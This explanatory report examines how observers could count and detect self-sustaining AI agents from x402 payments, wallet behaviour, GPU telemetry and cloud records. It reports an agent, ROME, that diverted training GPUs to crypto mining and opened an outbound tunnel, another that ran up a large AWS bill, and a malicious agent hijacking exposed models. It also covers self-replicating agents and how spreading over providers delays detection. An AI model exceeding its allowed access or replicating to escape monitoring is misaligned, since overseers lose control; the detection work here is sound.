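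TRM's starting total is itself incomplete. It covers only three chains, and *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports a month of x402 payments on a fourth. It also depends on a list of known facilitators, which can go out of date.

### Bitquery's $2.59 billion, and two loops

Bitquery, which also sells blockchain data, uses the broader definition in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). It counted every USDC payment with this kind of signature on five chains in August 2026, regardless of who posted it, and found 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion, almost fifty times what TRM found in sixteen months.

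One contract on the Arbitrum blockchain accounts for 88% of the money. It belongs to a bridge, a service that moves tokens from one blockchain to another, and the median payment to it was $749. Without the bridge, the month's total falls to $317 million, much of which comes from a trading venue on Polygon and from large transfers on Ethereum.

To find agents, Bitquery looked at the size and destination of each payment, reasoning that people move dollars while agents move fractions of a cent. By this rule, agents made 71% of the payments but moved very little money. The result is sensitive to the cutoff. The largest seller on Polygon charges exactly one cent, so a limit just below a cent would exclude 5.7 million payments, nearly half of those Bitquery attributes to agents. Petrel's five-cent sales would probably be too large to count as agent payments.

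Two repeating loops make up 83% of these supposed agent payments. On Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, about three every second. The receiving address has sent only six transactions. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million one-cent payments to a few dozen others in the month. Bitquery gives $57,000 as the total for agents on both chains in one place and for Polygon alone in another. The Polygon-only description must be right, because 5.7 million one-cent payments already come to $57,000.

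The loops might be wash trading, load tests, or one company's software paying another part of the same company, and the ledger doesn't show which. The Base wallet paid 183,820 different prices, so under TRM's rule about varying amounts it would look like a buyer trying different things. But TRM's earlier screens would remove it, because its seller has only one customer.

Without the loops, about 2.2 million payments a month remain, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers. Bitquery calls this "the honest size of agent commerce today". It is a better figure than 18.3 million, but it would still be easy to inflate. Someone who controls both ends of a payment gets the money back and loses at most the network fee, which on Base is about a fifth of a typical $0.006 payment. At that rate, about $2,600 in fees would double the monthly count, and under x402 the facilitator usually pays those fees.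 A sudden doubling of small payments is therefore weak evidence that the number of agents has doubled.

Solana doesn't fit this comparison because payments there carry no comparable mark. Bitquery counted transfers of a cent or less in which someone other than the owner paid the fee, and found 869,392 on one day in August, though this measure also picks up spam. If that day was typical, Solana has more of these small payments in a month than the five other chains have payments of all sizes. The transfers came from over 15,000 fee payers, and no seller received more than 5.4% of them, which looks more like a real market than Base or Polygon does.

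Bitquery's figures on sellers are more useful for finding self-sustaining agents, which need income. The median address that received a payment on Base in August took in $2.50 that month, less than Petrel pays for one day of its server. Registered agents did no better in the May study, where those on Base with traceable x402 income had a median of 70 cents over about three months, though this leaves out money that went through shared wallets or escrow accounts.

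Most sellers soon stop taking payments. Of the 79,301 that took fewer than ten payments in July, only 4.6% took any in August. But 95 sellers took 1,000 or more payments in July, and almost all of them were still trading in August. Petrel, with 12,000 sales a month, would belong to this group. An observer looking for addresses to examine could reasonably start with these 95, though most of them may well be ordinary companies.

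### How one month can have so many totals

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg, using data from the protocol's own website, reported $24 million in payments by AI agents. Data from the analytics provider Allium showed about $3 million. An analyst at Artemis, another data company, then removed wallets that repeatedly traded with themselves or passed money around in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine doesn't explain the gap between $24 million and $3 million.

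The table lists these figures with the others in dollars per month. The TRM rows are averages over the sixteen months from May 2025 to August 2026, so they don't show any growth within that period.

| Definition | Scope | Dollars per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every USDC payment with this kind of signature (Bitquery) | Five chains | 2,590,000,000 |
| The same, without the bridge | Five chains | 317,000,000 |
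| The same, on one chain | Base | 35,900,000 |
| The protocol website's figure (Levine) | Not stated | 24,000,000 |
| Payments through known facilitators (Hodge) | Three chains | 3,300,000 |
| Allium's data (Levine) | Not stated | 3,000,000 |
| After Artemis's wash-trading filter (Levine) | Not stated | 1,600,000 |
| After TRM's three screens | Three chains | 1,600,000 |
| Payments through known facilitators (*The Web4 Agent Economy*) | Base | 639,000 |
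| TRM's permissive test | Three chains | 120,000 |
| TRM's strict test | Three chains | 9,600 |

The top figure is about 270,000 times the bottom one. The figures cover different periods, but most of the gap comes from decisions about which payments count as x402, which of those count as real trade, and which buyers count as agents.

The two figures for Base isolate the effect of the first decision. *The Web4 Agent Economy* reports that known facilitators handled 11.6 million payments worth $639,000 on Base in the 30 days to 3 August. Bitquery's broader definition gives 9.7 million payments worth $35.9 million for August. The payment counts are fairly close, but the dollar totals differ by a factor of 56 because a few large transfers with the same kind of signature outweigh millions of tiny ones. Bridges and shops can easily distort dollar totals, and loops can easily distort payment counts.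 An observer should track both measures and be suspicious when only one changes.

Facilitator lists can also be very unreliable. Bitquery found that twenty wallets posted nine in ten of the payments it counted on Base. The same source funded all twenty, so they are probably a single system, but Bitquery couldn't identify its owner. The one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator posted no payments on Base in the same period.

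Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports $15.0 million in "adjusted volume" since May 2025, from 109.6 million transactions. That volume is a little over half of what remains after TRM's screening, but Visa doesn't give enough detail about its adjustments to tell whether the two figures agree.

Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has a commercial interest in the subject. TRM, Bitquery and Chainalysis sell analytics, and Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm. Hodge's article ends with a call for better monitoring of agents' payments, which is TRM's business, and Bitquery's ends with an invitation to use its data service. This doesn't make the figures wrong. Bitquery lists the main addresses behind its findings, so anyone with access to the chain data can check them. TRM describes its tests but gives no addresses, so its percentages are harder to reproduce.

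### The same transaction from a script and an agent

Analysts could close many of these gaps by agreeing on a list of facilitators, excluding bridges and publishing their wash-trading filters. They would then have a reliable measure of x402 trade. But "Agency cannot be read off a transaction", as Hodge puts it, so they would still have no count of agents.

Suppose Petrel's owner replaced it with a script of a few hundred lines that collected the same data from the port pages and sold it at the same price. The 400 daily transfers from brokers would continue, as would the payments for the server and the ship positions. Only the $12.50 for model credit would disappear from the ledger, and an observer could learn something from that only by knowing that the receiving address belonged to a model provider. If Petrel had been running an open-weight model on its own rented machine, the ledger would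 never have included that payment.

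## Recognising agents behind unlabelled wallets

Petrel appears in no registry, and neither of TRM's tests would detect it. To find agents like it, an observer has to start from unlabelled wallets and judge them by their behaviour. Analysts usually summarise each wallet's history as a set of numbers called features. They then group wallets that seem to share a controller, and train a program on labelled examples to classify the rest.

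### Turning a wallet's history into numbers

Timing is useful because people sleep. One measure is how evenly a wallet's transactions spread over the day. If p(h) is the share of transactions that fall in hour h, their entropy is

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

summed over the hours in which the wallet was active. A wallet that sends everything in the same hour of the day scores 0. One that is equally active for sixteen hours and silent for eight scores 4, and one that never rests scores about 4.58, the maximum. Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, added a measure that they call "sleepiness", which is the longest gap between transactions in each two-day window, averaged over all windows. Most people would score at least six or seven hours. The wallet behind the payment loop on Base, which according to Bitquery never paused for more than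 a few minutes in 52 days, would score close to zero.

People tend to choose round payment amounts, while programs often calculate them to the last decimal place. The number of addresses a wallet deals with, and the share of its money that goes to the largest recipient, can distinguish a shop from two wallets that trade only with each other.

Contract calls provide another group of features. The first few bytes of a transaction's data identify the function called, so an observer can often tell a token transfer from a trade or a loan. However, *The Web4 Agent Economy* couldn't assign a type to 52% of the 87,359 transactions it examined from wallets linked to declared agents. Of the rest, about two thirds moved tokens or gave permission to move them, and 31% were trades on decentralised exchanges.

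On the timing features, Petrel's payments would look like those of a person who pays bills early in the morning. It sends three a day, at 05:10, 05:12 and 07:05, which gives an entropy of 0.92 and a sleepiness of 22 hours. Its income arrives around the clock, on average every 3.6 minutes, but the brokers' programs determine that timing, and any web service with automated customers would have a similar record.

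x402 creates another difficulty. Because facilitators post the payments, a wallet that buys solely through x402 may never send a transaction of its own. Features such as the network fee offered then describe the facilitator. An observer can still work out the buyer's timing, but has to do so from the transfer entries in the USDC contract.

### Grouping wallets with a common controller

A Bitcoin transaction can spend from several addresses at once, but it must be signed with the key to each one. Analysts therefore commonly assume that addresses used together in this way have one owner. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has a single sender, so analysts can't use this method there. But a new wallet normally needs some ether to pay fees before it can send anything, and the transfer that supplies the ether links the wallet to its funder.

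*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* uses this link to look for Sybils among the wallets that rate registered agents. For each reviewer, the researchers found the address that first sent it the chain's own currency, then traced first funders back to a root. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. They also joined groups across chains, so if A first funded one reviewer on Base and another on BSC, both reviewers are in the same group. They excluded smart contracts as funders because many unrelated people can receive money through the same contract.

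This method flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base, 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BSC. BSC had only 76 reviewers, so its share amounts to about 45 wallets, compared with almost 2,800 on Base. Members of the largest groups rated long series of agents with the same few scores and the same tags, which is consistent with coordination. After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid rating left.

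A shared funder is weaker evidence than a shared key. Exchanges often send withdrawals from ordinary addresses, which a rule that excludes only contracts will miss. Strangers who use the same exchange can therefore end up in one group unless the analyst also removes known exchange wallets. A platform that gives each new user a few cents for fees has the same effect. The error rate of the percentages is unknown because nobody has a list of the true controllers to check them against.

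The evidence is stronger for the twenty wallets that post nine in ten of the payments Bitquery counted on Base. One wallet funded all twenty in the same instalments, to within a rounding error, and twenty unrelated customers of an exchange would be unlikely to withdraw identical series of amounts. However, Bitquery found that almost every apparent funder of these wallets was fake. Scammers had created counterfeit stablecoins with familiar names and sent them from addresses that resembled real ones, so a careless analyst would have linked the twenty wallets to unrelated people. Counting only transfers of the chain's own currency, as in the reviewer study, avoids counterfeit tokens.

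The twenty wallets served 74,942 sellers in August, but those sellers are not part of the group. An analyst who grouped sellers by who posted their payments would merge nearly all of Base's x402 market into one "controller".

Sybil detection methods are designed to expose one party posing as many, so they group related wallets together and undercount agents that replicate. Suppose Petrel starts nine copies, each with its own wallet, and sends each one its first funds. The funding graph would put all ten wallets in one group, and would do the same with a thousand. To count the agents, an observer has to keep the whole family tree and check which branches pay their own bills.

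Qu and colleagues describe a third arrangement besides separate wallets and a common one. Each copy keeps a private wallet and, when the balance passes a threshold, sends part of the surplus to a wallet shared with the developer. Those payments would link the copies even if they were first funded from different sources. However, an exchange creates a similar payment pattern when it gives each customer a deposit address and regularly moves the deposits to a central wallet.

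### Telling programs from people

Analysts have tried to detect bots on several blockchains. The 2024 survey *Machine Learning on Blockchain Data* lists earlier work on Bitcoin and on Steem, a blockchain for social media posts. Niedermayer and colleagues published the data and code for their study of Ethereum, which makes it a good example to examine closely.

The researchers took 100,000 blocks from September 2022, about two weeks of activity, and selected all 270 ordinary addresses that sent a transaction in the last two blocks. Two people independently labelled each address as human or bot, and a third broke the tie in 31 cases, which gave 137 bots and 133 humans. The researchers then calculated 83 features per address and trained several standard classifiers.

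The best known of these, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 83% of addresses correctly (confidence interval 77% to 88%). Its precision was 0.87 (87% of the addresses it flagged were bots) and its recall was 0.77 (it found 77% of the bots). In a sample of this size, it would find about 105 bots, miss about 32 and wrongly flag about 16 people. The five most influential features were the entropy of sending times, two measures of how often the address sent transactions, the highest fee rate it offered, and sleepiness.

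Niedermayer and colleagues also used a program to group the addresses without the labels. Exchange wallets and their customers' deposit wallets were particularly easy to pick out. This helps with funding graphs, because those wallets are the most likely to link unrelated owners.

The accuracy figure is weaker evidence about agents like Petrel than it seems. The sample included only addresses that sent a transaction in one of two particular blocks, and a wallet with three transactions a day would have had about a one in a thousand chance of doing so. The researchers acknowledge that very active addresses are overrepresented. Half of the sampled addresses were also bots, and precision would be lower in a population where bots are rarer.

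The labels are a further weakness. The annotators relied on information from the web, but also on graphs and summary statistics of each address's activity, and the classifier used the same kind of statistics to predict their labels. The 83% figure therefore partly measures how well the classifier reproduces the judgements of three people who saw similar evidence. If all three mistook a quiet bot for a person, the classifier would be scored as correct for making the same mistake.

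### Telling language models from scripts

The Ethereum study defines a bot as an address from which software has composed and sent at least one transaction without human oversight. That definition covers Petrel, but it would also cover the few hundred lines of code that could replace it.

No published classifier seems to distinguish AI agents using blockchain data alone. The nearest recent work uses behaviour in web browsers. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that agents pause while the model selects an action, then carry it out, and adapt to what they find on a page. Two of the more sophisticated detectors trained to separate bots from people missed more than a third of the agents.

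A blockchain preserves little of this rhythm. Ethereum adds a block only every 12 seconds, so a pause of a few seconds can disappear, and a wallet that makes three payments a day has very few pauses to measure. Adaptation might still be visible. If a data vendor raised its price and Petrel moved to a cheaper one the next morning, that would be some evidence of a decision-maker, but a person, or a script with a list of alternative vendors, could have made the same change.

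A better classifier would need wallets known to belong to agents, and the obvious sources of such labels are poor. Liu's dataset records the owner's wallet for each of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum's registry, and the agent's own wallet where there is one. Only 394 wallets owned all of these agents, so the dataset contains far fewer than 10,000 independent examples. The Web4 study linked 746 declared agents to 605 wallets, but it used the owner's wallet where the registry gave no separate agent wallet, so some of the "agent" wallets may be people's ordinary wallets.

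Public trading projects are no easier to verify. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started from 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and examined ten investment agents closely. Only three actively traded with pooled money. Four of the ten had publicly auditable addresses, but the researchers couldn't establish for any of them whether a program made the trades or a person signed them by hand. Developers of a popular framework for such agents told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. A classifier trained on these wallets could therefore end up detecting people who advertise AI rather than AI agents.

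### The pattern of a wallet that pays its way

Whether a wallet sustains itself is easier to determine, because most of the evidence is financial. Four signs together would justify a closer look.

| Sign | Petrel | Who else shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Income from many payers | 400 payments a day from brokers | Any online shop or data service |
| Regular payments to sellers of computing | $3 to a cloud company and $12.50 to a model provider every day | Any small software firm that pays in USDC |
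| No top-ups from a person | Nothing since spring from the address that first funded it | Any solvent business; a profitable trading bot |
| New wallets that get their first money from the old one and repeat the pattern | None | A firm that opens a wallet for each branch; a trader who runs several bots |

Trading bots usually don't show the second sign, since their visible costs are mostly network fees. But a bot's owner might well pay for its server from the same wallet. The wallet would then differ from an agent's only in its source of income, which would be a few exchange contracts rather than many customers.

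Funding graphs help check the third sign. The address that first funded Petrel probably belongs to its owner, so an observer can treat later transfers from the same group as top-ups and subtract them from income. Suppose the brokers bought only $500 worth of data in a month and the owner sent $50. Petrel's receipts of $550 would exceed its usual costs of $525.60, but without the top-up it would be $25.60 short. If the owner sent the money from an unrelated address, the observer would probably miss the top-up.

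The second sign depends on knowing which addresses belong to cloud companies and model providers. The companies know their own addresses, but few have reason to publish them, and some payment services create a new address for every invoice.

A wallet family can show all four signs without containing any AI. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a network of servers that share freely licensed videos and pay their own rent in Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each server manages its finances by fixed rules, without using a language model. It may extend its lease, or pay for a new server and give it a wallet with part of its own money. When it is close to running out, it sends whatever is left to a healthier server and lets its lease expire.

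Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server marketplace. With a lump sum of €10,000 and no income, the software's network grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running for most of 510 days, during which 268 started and 190 expired. Someone watching such a network on the public ledger might be able to track quite accurately when servers started and expired, but would be wrong to report that any of them was an AI agent. Dogariu and Pouwelse chose the income themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would pay enough to keep the servers going.

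### Projects that say they fund themselves

A few projects openly try to build self-sustaining agents. They could supply labelled examples for all of the methods above, provided that their agents actually cover their own costs.

The best-known self-sustaining agent is the Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen released as open source in February 2026. It has a wallet and is supposed to earn enough to buy its own computing. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that the agent saves money when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Wen writes in the project's documentation, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agent can rent servers and models from Conway Cloud, Wen's own marketplace, which takes stablecoins and requires no account or identity check. Christopher adds that nobody had yet verified whether the marketplace worked at scale.

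In practice, Wen was paying for the agents' servers. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that thousands of Automatons were running within days. Wen loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that successful ones wouldn't reveal their methods. A few may have covered their costs, but the population as a whole did not at that point.

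Accounts published in the name of individual agents are no more encouraging. Tiphis, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud and says that the agent pays for its computing in USDC, but this doesn't show that it earns enough to cover the bill. Another agent, samiopenlife, gives both spending and earnings in *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*. It reports a budget of $30 a day and total earnings of $50, about 2% of what it cost to run. All five of its sales channels had failed within the first 40 days. Both accounts are unverified, and a person could have written either. These wallets would be most useful as labelled examples of agents that do not sustain themselves, which a detector also needs.

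Spore.fun, which started in December 2024, came closer. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to pay for computing. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with their own wallets. If it missed that target in time, it was supposed to destroy itself. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) found that the self-funding and reproduction worked as designed. The first agent had thirteen descendants over four generations, but by May 2025 only the original was still running. Its wallet held $114,072, in theory enough to rent a GPU at $2 an hour for more than six years.

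Whether the agent earned this money is debatable, because people bought its tokens mainly in the hope that the price would rise, which makes them closer to speculators than customers. Yu and colleagues studied eleven agent treasuries on the same blockchain and found that they had over $30 million in paper gains, while holders of the agents' tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million. An agent with such a treasury can survive for a long time without selling anything useful. Its wallet would pass a solvency test, but its income would look nothing like Petrel's, so a detector trained on one kind of agent could easily miss the other.

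Spore.fun provides evidence that outsiders can spot replication quickly. Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new agents' launches, and bought a new agent's token in the same block it appeared in. According to Hu and Rong, this wiped out a whole generation of agents, and the developers had to change how launches worked. The snipers had a large advantage over a general observer, because the project was well publicised and they knew of a parent agent to watch. But once someone has identified one replicating agent, they may be able to find its offspring in seconds rather than months.

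### Where the trail ends

All of these methods need an unbroken chain of public transactions, and ordinary financial services constantly break it. When a wallet sends money to an exchange, the exchange pools it with other customers' deposits and pays later withdrawals from the pool. Only the exchange's own records link a deposit to a withdrawal. If the exchange verifies its customers, an investigator with legal powers can ask it for a name, but a member of the public cannot trace the money any further. This is why many funding trees have their root at an exchange.

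Privacy coins are cryptocurrencies that hide the sender, the recipient or the amount of a payment. An observer may see money go to a service that trades these coins, but usually can't match it to money that comes out elsewhere. People use privacy coins for many lawful reasons, so this gap in the record is weak evidence of anything.

Card payments cause errors because they aren't recorded on the blockchain. An agent that pays its cloud bill by card seems to have no computing costs, and if a person pays the bill with their own card, the agent's finances look better than they are. Some of the money behind the Automatons came from Wen's credit cards, so anyone judging those agents by their wallets alone would have overestimated how close they were to sustaining themselves.

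## What cloud and GPU companies can see

Even when an agent pays by card, the cloud company has an invoice, a customer account and a list of the machines the agent rented. It also measures how heavily those machines are used, which payment records don't show. Cloud companies already use this information to catch people who mine cryptocurrency on stolen accounts, and that experience is the best available guide to how well they might find agents.

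### Records that exist without opening a customer's files

A cloud company knows what type of machine each customer rents, which narrows down the possible uses, since hardly anyone rents eight H100s to host a website. The company can also tell whether an order came through its website or from a program, how many machines an account starts at once, and how long it keeps each one. It also has sign-up details, payment methods and flow records.

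Most customers rent virtual machines, which are shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers. Google Cloud does not inspect the programs running inside them, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It infers cryptocurrency mining from unusual processor and memory use, and from accounts that create many machines in quick succession.

GPUs offer more to measure, because Nvidia's cards have built-in counters for processor load, memory use, power draw, temperature, clock speeds and the data moving on and off the card. Software can read these every second without slowing the customer's work, but on some rentals only the customer's own software can read them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a study of how an inspector could check on a data centre, argues that the counters are weak mainly because the party under inspection controls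 the software that reports them. The study instead used a probe on the GPU's power supply to record 1,610 traces from 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A rental company that owns its hardware could fit a similar probe.

When several customers share one GPU, the software that divides it between them hides the low-level measurements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this prevents anyone from attributing the computing to a particular customer. If ten copies of Petrel shared a GPU with a design studio, their computing would be very hard to separate from the studio's.

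### Inference, training and mining on a GPU

During inference, a model processes its input in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model over it. A training run also tends to keep its GPUs busy in a regular cycle for hours or days, and a large run moves a lot of data between them.

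A GPU used for inference holds the model in memory all day, but its processor works only when a request arrives. Mining software keeps the processor close to full load around the clock and exchanges small messages with a mining pool, a service that divides the work and the proceeds among many miners.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well GPU counters distinguish training from other work. The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. A random forest classifier, given 30 seconds of readings at a time, correctly identified whether a GPU was training a model in 98.2% of cases. The classifier caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It did worse against some unfamiliar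 methods of disguising training. If a company checked 10,000 GPUs doing other work once each, that error rate would produce about 300 false alarms.

Earlier classifiers did nearly as well. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) cites 95% accuracy on over 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre, but cautions that such results may not carry over to a commercial cloud.

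All this work has limited value for finding agents, because its purpose is to enforce rules on training, and a self-sustaining agent mostly does inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly put an agent's GPU in the "not training" group, along with miners, film studios and idle machines. They mention another system, WAVE, that can distinguish families of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but its measurements make the workload take 13 to 54 times as long. Even a perfect version would identify only the kind of model, not what its answers are used for. Petrel, as first described, doesn't rent a GPU, so its cloud company has no GPU counters to read.

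### Catching miners on stolen accounts

Illicit mining is easier to detect, and cloud companies have had years of practice at it. In November 2025, attackers used stolen credentials to break into the accounts of customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and had miners running within ten minutes. According to The Hacker News (2025), AWS's automated monitoring first detected the activity on 2 November. Engineers recognised a coordinated campaign because they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts. But the attackers had changed settings to slow the response, and the campaign was still going when AWS published its account in December.

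Thieves now also steal access to language models, which security companies call LLMjacking. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Even at $100,000 a day, reaching $1 million would take ten days, so some victims or their cloud companies probably overlooked conspicuous spending for more than a week.

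Part of the delay comes from how companies set their alerts. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day of stolen model use. AWS's activity log records model calls and machine orders within minutes, but their cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. An alert based on spending can therefore arrive up to a day later than one based on logged activity.

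All of these cases have a victim. Someone whose bill jumps from $15 to $14,000 will complain, and the complaint confirms that the activity was illicit. Petrel pays its own bill of $3 a day, so its cloud company has no complaint to investigate and no loss to recover. The company would have to search for an agent among customers who cause it no trouble.

Comparing accounts with each other, the method that exposed the AWS campaign, may be more useful for finding agents than any alarm on a single machine. Copies of an agent would probably start from the same files, contact the same addresses and order the same type of server. But strangers who install the same free software also produce matching accounts. The thousands of Automatons that ran within days of that project's release would have looked alike whether they had copied themselves or their owners had each installed one.

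### How three agents came to light

A team at Alibaba trained a model, ROME, to carry out programming tasks as an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the team's own account of what happened during training. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the model's logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs to mining and opened a tunnel to an outside computer, which could have let someone there bypass the firewall.

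Nobody had asked for the mining or the tunnel, although people were running the agent and paying for its machines. *Let It Flow* does not give the time between the first violation and the first alert. Finding the cause evidently took longer than raising the alarm, since the violations continued over several runs. The team identified the cause only because it had both the firewall's records and the model's logs. If an outside customer had been training the model, the cloud company would have had only the firewall's records, which wrongly suggested a hacked server, and would probably have sent the customer a routine warning.

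DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise using the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an agent applied to join, calling itself "a friendly AI agent". Its owner had given it full access to an AWS account and a deadline for indexing the network. According to InfoQ, it ordered five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, then reran its setup repeatedly, which duplicated the whole order. Members of DN42 estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

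AWS would have logged the orders within minutes, but the alarm came from the card charge. DN42's members knew about the agent from the start because it had told them what it was. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) also quotes a member who asked that same morning about a "recent surge of llm registrations". Volunteers who read every application had noticed the growing number of agents, at least informally, while AWS, which was renting machines to one of them, apparently had not. These agents disclosed what they were, so the episode provides little evidence about agents that don't.

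In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported on a malicious agent that looks for AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan its attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that Symantec had set up a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. During the summer, the people operating the agent sent its complete instructions to the decoy, expecting a real model to carry them out. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, including breaking into other systems, stealing passwords and installing cryptocurrency miners. The capture is good evidence of what the operators wanted, but the decoy did not carry out any of the instructions, so we can't tell from it how well the agent worked. It also doesn't show how long the agent had already been in use.

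The decoy's log would be a poor basis for a count. It contained over 127,000 requests, mostly simple probes, from tens of thousands of addresses. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a mining script arrived a day after the instructions and came from a different address, one of a rotating set. Counting addresses could therefore count one operator many times.

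Zenity Labs saw similar activity on its own decoys. Between March and May 2026, three operators used its exposed model servers, two of them to run automated penetration-testing tools. Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of about 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, in more than 130 countries. The company that hosts such a server would have trouble noticing the theft. Cryptocurrency mining stands out on a web server because web servers rarely run at full load, but a stranger's inference on a machine rented for inference looks like heavy use by the customer.

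Some thieves rent new machines instead. SiliconANGLE reports that in April an attacker used an exposed access token to order powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense. The article also describes an attacker who kept its use of AI inside compromised clouds, where model providers could not monitor it. The cloud company then has some of the few records of that use.

### What a cloud company would see of Petrel

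| Record | Petrel | A small firm selling the same data | A stolen account used for mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | The owner's details, from the spring | A founder's details | The victim's details |
| Payment | $3 every day, on time | A similar amount, on time | The victim's card, until the victim objects |
| Machines | One small server | One or two small servers | Many powerful machines within minutes |
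| Traffic | 400 queries from brokers; 2,000 pages from port websites; 900 calls to a model provider | Much the same | Steady contact with a mining pool |
| Logins by a person | Few or none | A few a month | A login from an unfamiliar place |

Only the last row might distinguish Petrel from the firm, and it is weak evidence because many owners of well-built services leave them alone for months, and the owner of an agent might log in every week just to look at it.

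Renting a GPU would not make Petrel much easier to spot. If each of its 900 daily calls kept the GPU busy for ten seconds, the GPU would work for two and a half hours a day, or about 10% of the time, in short bursts between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. A small shop's customer service chatbot could easily produce the same readings.

Replication would also look like ordinary cloud use. Many companies use autoscaling, in which a program orders more machines when demand rises and releases them when it falls. If Petrel ordered a second server and started a copy of itself there, the activity log would record a program ordering a machine, which happens for thousands of other customers every hour. A copy that opened its own account would be easier to notice, at least if the company compared the payment details or files of new accounts with those of existing ones.

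Google already offers customers a service that monitors AI agents running on its own agent hosting service. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for contact with mining pools, as in the ROME case, and for port scanning, which checks a network for open connections and was part of the DN42 agent's job. The service reports findings in near real time. It has no detector for an agent funding itself, which isn't in itself a security threat, and it covers only agents that someone has openly deployed as agents. It also discards the data it collects unless it finds an incident, which protects customers but prevents Google from using the data later to work out how many well-behaved agents had been running.

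### Large clouds, small renters and decentralised markets

Practice varies widely within each group of sellers, so the table gives only a rough pattern.

| Seller | Typical identity check | What it can observe | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Payment card and often a phone number; more questions before a new customer can rent many GPUs | Orders, bills, load and traffic across a very large number of accounts | Small, solvent customers get little attention |
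| Smaller GPU company | An email address and a card, or prepayment in cryptocurrency | Much the same for its own customers, if it owns the machines | Fewer security staff; some companies resell other companies' machines |
| Decentralised GPU market | Often only a wallet | Each machine's owner can observe load, power and traffic | No single company has an overview of the customers |

A card and a phone number are much weaker evidence of identity than the documents a bank asks for. Even a strict check shows only who opened the account, not who or what is using it now. Petrel's owner would have passed a strict check in the spring, before losing interest.

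Identity checks may still slow a population down, because every copy that opens its own account has to pass one. If models still find these checks as hard to pass as they did in the RepliBench tests, agents that expand on their own would tend to use sellers that don't require them, such as Conway Cloud, the marketplace built for the Automatons. Those sellers may also be the least likely to have staff who watch for unusual accounts. A large cloud company that found no agents on its own servers would then learn little about whether they were running elsewhere.

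When a small company resells access to a bigger company's GPUs, the bigger company has the power readings and the reseller has the customer's name. Neither can match the readings to the name without asking the other.

Some decentralised GPU markets record each rental on a public blockchain, with the addresses of both sides and the price. Anyone could then see that Petrel's wallet had rented a GPU, which they couldn't see if Petrel had paid a large cloud company by card. The public record doesn't show what the GPU was doing. The GPU's owner could measure that, but may be a private individual with a few graphics cards at home.

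### Why a population can be small everywhere

Suppose a cloud company notices a family of similar agents once it has 100 of them as customers. Ten agents that double every month would reach that number in a little over three months if they all used the same company. If they spread evenly over 32 companies, no company would have 100 until the total reached 3,200, which would take more than eight months. Each doubling of the number of companies delays detection by a month.

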